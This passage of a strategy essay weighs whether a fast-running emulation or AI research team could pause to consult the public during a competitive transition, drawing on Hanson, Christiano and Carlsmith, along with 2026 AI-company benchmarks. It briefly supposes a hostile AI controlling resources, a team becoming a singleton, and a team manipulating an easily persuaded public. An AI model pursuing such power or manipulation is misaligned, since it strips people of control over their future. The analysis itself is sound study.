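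Economic growth and thinking speed need not rise together. Hanson argues that the speed of emulations would add little to growth, which he attributes mainly to stronger competition, the greater importance of computers, and factories that can make new workers as quickly as other equipment. So an economy could double every month even if its emulations ran at only five times human speed. Over two years, a team in that economy would experience ten years, while its rivals would double in size 24 times. In an economy that doubled yearly, a team at *k* = 1,000 would face little pressure from rivals over the same two years but would have 2,000 subjective years to drift. A transition is short in every way that matters only if both the number of doublings and the subjective time are small.

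Salamon sees the extra subjective time as an advantage. With a four-year lead, like the American lead in building the atomic bomb, a team running at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures before anyone caught up. But only four years would pass for people outside the team, so it would have far less time to find out whether anyone else agreed with it.

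### Racing first and consulting afterwards

A team could avoid falling behind by racing as hard as anyone and putting its questions to the public once it was safe. One advantage of this plan is that ordinary people would be only a year or two older by then, and most would still want roughly what they wanted when the team began.

Assadi traces this kind of plan to Shulman's 2012 argument about settling space. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start spreading from neighbouring stars at about the same time. One wants to fill the star systems it reaches with people leading rich, happy lives. The other, whose members he calls locusts, wants only to spread as fast as it can. Shulman thinks the first would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could also put nearly everything into expansion until it reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn to making people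 happy.

Self-copying probes would already have to carry huge stores of data for navigation and construction, so an extra instruction about what to do at the end might slow them by only a trillionth. After probes without the instruction had travelled ten billion light-years, those with it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. The instruction wouldn't have to state the final goal. It could tell the probes to obey orders that would arrive later, so the consultation could take place after launch.

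The alignment researcher Christiano developed this idea into what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which the philosopher Carlsmith explains in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Under this assumption, people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their competitors do. Someone who wants to make people happy can gather resources the same way as a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and so compete with it, differing only in what they finally build.

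Christiano's version concerns flexible influence, meaning money, computers and power whose owners can decide later how to use them. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The people can split into 99 groups that each do what the AI does, and by symmetry they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to start from. He has also listed ways it could fail.

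If an accelerated team imitates a rival that never consults anyone, it can't consult ordinary people along the way. It can only save its influence and promise to consult them later. Shulman's probes could probably preserve an instruction to do this, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct any errors. But emulations are people who learn from experience, and at *k* = 1,000 they would have to honour a promise made 2,000 subjective years earlier. The team could leave saved copies of its founders with its sponsors, who would restart them when the race was over. The team's members at that point would then have to hand over control to founders who had missed everything since they were saved.

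Once the transition ends, the competitors might no longer want to stop racing. Assadi points out that competition can change what they care about, so even if they are later free to choose their future, they will choose differently. Carlsmith describes how this could happen. Power and growth are useful for almost any purpose, and someone who comes to love them for their own sake will probably pursue them harder than someone who sees them only as means. Selection then favours people who value power for itself. A team that raced throughout the transition would be under this pressure the whole time, and would be least likely to notice its effects if it was winning.

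### Rivals with fewer scruples

Carlsmith distinguishes failures of the strategy-stealing assumption from ordinary arms races. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both gain if they can coordinate. When strategy stealing fails, one side has an advantage that the other can't copy without giving up something it values.

He lists several such advantages. A competitor may be willing to lie and steal, or to use methods that cause great suffering. It may have no fragile humans to protect, or hold values that are easier to persuade people to accept. It may also save money by not caring whether its values drift, or act faster because it never checks whether it is making a mistake, even by its own standards.

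The last two are the advantages that a rival would have over a team that plans to consult people later. To make sure it will still want to consult them, the team has to test saved states, reset copies and keep honest records, which takes resources even if it never pauses for an answer. If these precautions lengthened its doubling time by 10%, it would fall behind by the same factors as a team that spent one day in eleven waiting.

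Carlsmith worries most about locusts, a term he uses much as Shulman did. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. A competitor that wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would not do that. Shulman answers that such competitors can burn resources too while there are still galaxies to win, and stop when few are left. The race will end because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. But the galaxies wasted during the race would still be gone. How much this matters depends on the physics of settling space, in which Carlsmith says he is not an expert.

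No one could make a deal with locusts to slow down, either. Two ordinary rivals can both gain from a slower race, but a locust wants the race itself. In an arms race, as Carlsmith puts it, "they love to build weapons." Such a rival would keep to a common pace only if someone could impose it.

The usual remedy is to stop locusts from coming into existence, or at least from becoming powerful. That could require limits on reproduction, economic growth, new technology or the settlement of space, and an authority able to enforce them everywhere. Carlsmith compares this authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. The authority could become a tyranny, or it could stagnate by keeping out newcomers. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a lot of this control, at least over locusts.

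Carlsmith is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to be very intelligent to outcompete one another, and any mind able to think about itself may be conscious. He says that some people might feel about such a world as they feel about nature today, with its mixture of good and bad. But he thinks the chance of something much worse is too high to let the competition run freely.

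### What has to come after the race

Shulman's settlers can stop racing once there are no more galaxies to reach. A team on Earth has no such endpoint, and after two years of rapid growth its rivals may be as dangerous as ever. Its promise to consult people later means something only if the team will eventually be able to keep it safely. A singleton, a lasting agreement or a strong defensive advantage could each make that possible.

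If the team became a singleton, it could consult people for as long as it liked, though nobody could make it do so. If a rival became one instead, the team's promise to consult people would be worthless. In a race to the finish against one equal rival, the team would have a roughly even chance of either outcome.

An agreement reached after the race would have to last far longer than the pauses that AI companies discussed in 2026, and by then the parties might be very unequal. Assadi illustrates the difficulty with two countries that both think the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They would lose less by skipping the war and giving the stronger country 60% of whatever is in dispute. But that would make it even stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands. A cautious group with 18% of the world's resources would have the same trouble trusting a rival with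 82%.

Future technology might make promises more reliable. The parties could leave large sums with a third party that would pay out if one of them cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce the agreement. Assadi doubts that rivals could trust a machine they had built together. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much data it analysed so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a genuine warhead, which would have let a country dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons.

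### Defence without agreement

A group with strong enough defences doesn't need to control its rivals or get them to cooperate. Assadi suggests that groups with uncompetitive values might compete well for a while, then turn to what they really care about once they are safe from attack.

The Andaman Islanders had that kind of safety for thousands of years, until farming societies had ships that could reach them, and some still live much as their ancestors did. They hadn't created the barrier that protected them and couldn't maintain it when ships improved. After Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858, disease killed most of the people whom the settlers reached. The most isolated group, on North Sentinel Island, now depends on a stronger party, the Indian government, which has chosen to leave it alone and bans visitors.

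An accelerated team's defences would have to withstand changes as great as the one from canoes to steamships, perhaps within two years. How long they lasted would depend on how quickly rivals outgrew the team. If the team can hold out against an attacker with up to ten times its resources, and its doubling time is 10% longer than that of a rival that doubles monthly, it will be safe for about three years. If the rival doubles every two weeks, with the same 10% gap, the team will be safe for less than a year and a half. A limited defensive advantage therefore protects the team only temporarily. Lasting safety requires either a defence that no amount of resources can overcome or an end to the difference in growth.

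An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives a team at *k* = 1,000 three subjective weeks to respond. An attack over a computer network can cross half the world in less than a tenth of a second, which gives the team about a minute. A team that suspends itself while it waits for the public to answer would have no time to respond to either. It would have to leave some members running as guards, and those members would go on drifting during the wait.

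### Defence in space

Many people who hope for a lasting defensive advantage expect to find it in space. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, has explained the case for this using an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each has settled its whole galaxy and invented everything useful there is to invent.

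A laser powered by many stars could destroy a planet in a fraction of a second, without warning. But the attacker would see its target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but not settlements that changed course at random. Projectiles travelling at nine tenths of the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. But they would give the defender up to a quarter of a million years' warning, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would have to slow down before they arrived, and their engines would be visible for thousands of years.

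Wiblin concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage, which would grow with distance. Carlsmith is less convinced, and says he is surprised by how confidently people often tell him that defence will win in space. A commenter on his talk put the probability of defence winning at about 80%, and inferred that letting locusts compete freely would waste about 20% of the value of the future, much less than Carlsmith seemed to fear.

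Even if Wiblin is right, this advantage is no use to a team in the middle of a transition, because it depends on being scattered across a galaxy, with hidden reserves and sensors everywhere. Wiblin stresses that humanity, by contrast, lives on one planet whose orbit anyone could predict. Two rival teams on Earth would have none of the distance that makes galaxies safe. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to ever affect one another. Anyone who relied on that for safety would have to compete until then, and might have to give up a great deal in the meantime.

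Strong defences in space would help a cautious group keep what it already holds, but they would also make speed more valuable at the start, because the first settlers of a galaxy could never be displaced. Wiblin thinks the brief period of settlement, perhaps a few million years, will decide who owns almost everything. A group that stayed behind for a century to consult people would lose little if nobody else was leaving. But if a rival had already left for the same galaxies at the same speed, it would reach every one of them a century earlier. The commenter who put the chance of defensive advantage at 80% also warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect.

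### A long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is really valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. They call this second stage the long reflection. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths ranging from Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to William MacAskill's "perhaps... a million years".

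Hanson objects that irreversible change is normal. People make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these can add up to something extremely hard to undo. To prevent this for centuries, somebody would have to control far more of ordinary life than they would to prevent a few specific disasters. Hanson thinks such a system should be called a world government. People who grew up under it might come to see a world without change as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could block the decision, and the reflection might never end.

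Supporters could reply that they would allow most changes and forbid only irreversible ones. But almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort and sacrifice, so somebody would have to decide how much was too much. Whoever decided would have much of the power that worries Hanson. The reply works best for a few clear cases, such as sending probes to other galaxies, which are also the cases that matter most to people who favour a long reflection.

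In a later post, *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson adds a reason to expect humanity to decide badly if it decided everything together. He thinks cultures improve mainly by competing, and that the world's elites already share a single culture, which makes it easier for them to agree. He expects this shared culture to decay because it has no rivals to replace it when it goes wrong, though others will eventually take its place. If he is right, the peace that gives people time to reflect also removes one of the main ways their mistakes get corrected.

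Removing the great risks before people reflect could also require the kind of irreversible decisions they are meant to reflect on. For example, a government that made the world safe by banning certain technologies or kinds of minds would already have answered some of the most important questions.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai proposes a more demanding process, in which people correct their flaws as well as take time to think. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible arguments. Ord replied that he saw this as part of the same project. He thinks of the long reflection as continuing the messy process by which philosophy, politics and religion have improved morality over thousands of years. Dai still disagreed with the order in Ord's book, which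 puts safety before reflection. Dai thinks humanity will be safe only after most of the correction is done, because until then people could lock in a mistake or stop too early out of overconfidence.

Fast minds make the schedule harder to keep. If ordinary people reflected for 10,000 years, a team at *k* = 1,000 that kept running would live through ten million years. To avoid that, it and every other accelerated team would have to suspend themselves for nearly all of that time. Emulations could do the reflecting themselves and finish in ten calendar years, but ordinary people were asked to do it because emulations drift.

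The flaws on Dai's list also weaken the plan to race first and consult afterwards. In a two-year race at *k* = 1,000, the team would have 2,000 subjective years to study persuasion, while only two years passed for the public. People who are easy to manipulate might approve whatever such a team proposed, even if the team wanted an honest answer. The team could reduce this danger by setting the consultation's rules before the race, including who would write the questions and who could speak against its proposals, and by giving outsiders the power to enforce those rules.

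## How likely it is that one of the conditions holds

A team that wants to consult ordinary people needs only one of four things: a long lead, an agreement to wait, a transition short enough to be harmless, or a position it can defend. Nobody seems to have estimated the chance that a team will have at least one of them. The closest thing in the literature is Assadi's formula for the larger question of whether competition or human choice will decide the future. It can be adapted to estimate this chance.

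### Assadi's lower bound

If competition decides the future whenever all three of Assadi's escapes are missing, then

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone puts these chances at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The product is 0.294, so they should believe there is at least a 29% chance that competition decides the future. Chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give 58%. Someone who accepts the two 0.7s but is 80% sure that defence will win has a third chance of 0.2, which gives about 10%.

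All these numbers are illustrations. Assadi gives no estimates, because he aims to show how confident a person has to be to dismiss the danger. If the three factors are equal, a person must give each escape at least a 63% chance of working out, given that the ones before it have failed, for the bound to fall below 5%.

The formula gives a minimum because an escape from competition may be temporary. Assadi imagines a world government that lasts a million years and then breaks up into rival states, after which competition would shape most of the remaining time. He also adjusts for the chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI. A 20% chance would lower the 29% to about 24%.

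History is of little help in estimating the individual factors. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the largest human communities have grown from foraging bands to superpowers, which might suggest that a world government comes next. Countries restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government.

Some theorists expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, since they could show each other their code and prove they will keep their promises. Anyone sure of this would set the coordination factor very low. Assadi is not persuaded, because an AI system built like today's might understand its own code no better than people understand their brains. Emulations would have the same difficulty, since they are copies of brains.

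### The same calculation for an accelerated team

For a team that wants to consult people, the formula becomes

P(cannot afford to wait) ≥ P(no long lead) × P(no agreement) × P(no harmless short window) × P(no defensible position)

where each chance after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. With 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, again only as an illustration, the product is 0.40. The team then has at most a 60% chance of being able to wait. If it would actually consult people half the time when it could afford to, the chance that it does so is at most 30%.

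A lead counts as long if it covers all the waiting the team has planned, so the result depends on how much the team wants to ask people. Six weekend polls take only 12 days. The first factor, the chance of lacking a lead that long, might then be 0.2 instead of 0.8, which would lower the product to 0.10. Four citizens' juries would take 20 weeks, and with a first factor of 0.9 the product would be 0.45. A team that is behind has no lead, so its first factor is 1 and the product is 0.50.

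A world government or a lasting treaty is also less likely to come about in the few years a team has to get through than at some point in humanity's whole future.

### Why the conditions depend on each other

Estimating each of the four chances separately and multiplying them gives the wrong answer if the same circumstances make several conditions fail together.

Suppose that a gradual transition and an abrupt one are equally likely, and that each of the four conditions independently has a 60% chance of failing in a gradual transition and a 95% chance in an abrupt one. The chance that all four fail is then 13% in the gradual case and 81% in the abrupt one, which averages 47%. Averaging each condition's chance of failing first gives 77.5%, and multiplying four of those gives only 36%. This second method overestimates the chance that at least one condition holds by 11 percentage points.

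The number of leading teams is one such circumstance. If each team has an independent 90% chance of joining an agreement and keeping to it, an agreement between two teams holds 81% of the time, one among six holds 53% of the time, and one among ten holds 35% of the time. So when no team has a long lead, the chance of an agreement depends partly on how many teams are level. Two level teams may find an agreement fairly easy, since neither has to stop while the other catches up, but an agreement among ten is much less likely.

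Fast AI progress could make the conditions either less or more likely to hold. Talks on the Baruch Plan ran for three years without success, while the takeoff in Gan's model of the race between AI companies lasts 18 months. Diplomats in that scenario would have to finish most of their work before the takeoff started. But fast progress could also end the transition sooner, and it makes each month of a lead worth more.

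Defence also affects the value of a lead. Assadi points out that the more technology favours defence, the faster one country would have to pull ahead to overwhelm the others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. Strong defences probably make agreements easier too, because a country that could survive being cheated for a few weeks risks less by signing.

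### How far ahead the leading companies are

No accelerated teams exist yet, but AI companies will most likely build the first ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks how closely matched these companies' models are with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, were roughly tied at the top of the index.

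The weeks before the tie show how briefly a lead can last. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's September analysis of the index found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google's three-point gap equaled about two and a half months of progress. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch's newsletter reported its record score of 174, which was more than four months of ordinary progress ahead of any earlier model. OpenAI had roughly matched it by 17 November.

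OpenAI must have been developing GPT-6.2 Astra for some time, since it did not do four months of work in eight days, but the public scores did not show how close it was. Conversely, two companies whose products tie may have very different unreleased models, and those are the models that would do the accelerated research.

Other rankings differ on which model is first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but thought it poor at software engineering. The previous generation was similarly split. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model held the record in mathematics, while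 Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering.

A company that leads in one field and trails in another cannot assume that it is safe to stop. The field that matters most to the race argument is probably AI research, since it determines how fast everything else improves. Even the best models are not ready to take over that research. Hong tried six of them on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none did as well as Epoch would expect of an employee.

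There is therefore little evidence that any one company has a long lead over its nearest rival. A lead of a few weeks is quite possible, and would give the company time for several weekend polls if it knew it had one.

### How far behind China and the open-weight models are

If the leading American companies agreed to wait together, their lead over everyone else would matter more than the gaps between them. The latest estimate of that lead in months comes from Epoch and covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index. OpenAI had released a model that scored 157 in March and one that scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

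According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse overall than American ones in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper and may have had reasons to prefer a small number, but both reports describe a shrinking gap. To estimate from these percentages how many months China needs to catch up, we would also need to know how quickly scores rise on the same tests.

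The difference in hardware is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from chip sales and the site's power supply, which they estimated from satellite pictures of cooling equipment. They found that the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

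This compares single buildings or campuses, but a country can spread its chips over many. The gap looks smaller in national figures that cover all kinds of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and expect 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. But much of that capacity does not run AI, and Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

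China has nearly caught up with the United States in AI models, though it remains far behind in chips. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts attribute this partly to Chinese companies' more efficient methods, and followers can also learn from what leaders publish and sell. A lead in chips may matter more once the researchers are software, because a country with ten times the chips could then run about ten times as many researchers.

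A group of American companies waiting together could plausibly have a lead of around six months in some fields. That would leave about three months for consultation, as in the earlier worked example. The companies would also have to be sure that their lead was not shrinking faster than they thought.

### What a lead is worth in progress

The length of a lead in months determines how long the leader can wait, but the danger of losing the lead depends on how much more a team can do than its rival. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) offers one way to convert months into a difference in capability. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes in half its attempts. On METR's tasks, mostly in software, time horizons double about every 3.6 months,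 and the best public models reach about 27 hours.

A six-month lead then equals about 1.7 doublings. The table shows what a follower could do while the leader's model had a time horizon of 27 hours.

| Lead | Doublings | Leader's time horizon compared with follower's | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
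| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

If the leader is six months ahead, its AI can do tasks that take a person more than three working days, while the follower's AI can do tasks that take about one. That is a large commercial advantage, but it is unclear whether it is a large military one, because nobody knows how long the tasks an AI system can complete would have to be before its owner could dominate a nuclear power.

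On this scale, a leader seems to lose little by consulting people. If it stopped all work for a five-week citizens' jury, it would give up about a third of a doubling, and a follower's time horizon would grow by about 25% in the meantime. During a weekend poll, the follower's time horizon would grow by a little over 1%.

A six-month lead may come to represent more progress than it does now. Sytsma cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that better software currently has the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months, and that automating AI research might make this three to six times faster. A six-month lead in software would then be equal to three to six doublings, or 8 to 64 times as much computing power, rather than the one doubling it equals now. The leader would still have only six months to consult people, but would give up a much larger advantage by using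 all of that time.

### How abrupt the transition might be

Forecasters disagree about whether such an acceleration is coming soon. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right about both, AI that matches the best experts in every field would arrive only about two years after the first accelerated research teams.

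The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation of work was 2040.

Google DeepMind has supplied evidence for both views. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment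 for faster Gemini releases*).

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events.

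These forecasters have recently been too cautious. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the earlier dates more weight than the panel did.

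But we can't infer much from the date of arrival about how abrupt the change will be. AI could reach the level of human researchers in 2028 and improve slowly afterwards, or reach it in 2045 and transform the world in a few months. A team that wants to consult people might be worse off with a sudden change in 2045 than with a gradual one that began in 2028, although the later date would give governments more time to prepare an agreement.

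The overall result depends heavily on the chance of an abrupt transition. In the earlier example, all four conditions failed 13% of the time in a gradual transition and 81% of the time in an abrupt one. The overall chance that all four fail is therefore 27% if an abrupt transition has a 20% chance, and 68% if it has an 80% chance. Two people who disagree only about how likely an abrupt transition is could reach opposite conclusions about whether a team will probably be able to wait.

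### The chance that one project dominates

Few people have published a probability that a single project will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The clearest is Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of at least 30%, which rested partly on an argument he later corrected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that the winner of a race would dominate, do not give a number.

Sytsma's simulations rest on assumptions that nobody can yet check, so the percentages they produce are not forecasts. To set the highest rate at which a lead in AI quality could compound, Sytsma assumed that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for overall quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader after rivals had copied what they could. These assumptions give a rate of about 0.5 a year, which would double the gap, measured on a log scale,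 in about 17 months. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the rate would be 0.21 and doubling would take 40 months.

Kokotajlo's 30% chance that some project dominates is split among all the projects. If three were equally well placed, each would have a 10% chance of dominating and face a 20% chance that another did. But a team can have enough of a lead to consult people without being close to dominating. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of a team's chance of having the lead it needs.

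There seem to be no published estimates of any of the four chances for emulations, and no index ranks emulation projects. The closest thing to an estimate is Hanson's guess that the first successful project would not be much more than a year ahead, but he attaches no probability to it.

Some of the evidence about AI companies would also apply to emulations. Emulations would need many chips, so whoever owned the largest data centres could run the most of them, and on present trends that would be American companies. The small gaps between AI models are a poorer guide to how close emulation projects would be. A company can narrow a rival's lead in language models by distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's outputs, but it could not rebuild a scanned brain from a few conversations with it. It would have to steal the file or scan a brain itself, so a project that protected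 its files might keep its lead for longer than AI companies do now.
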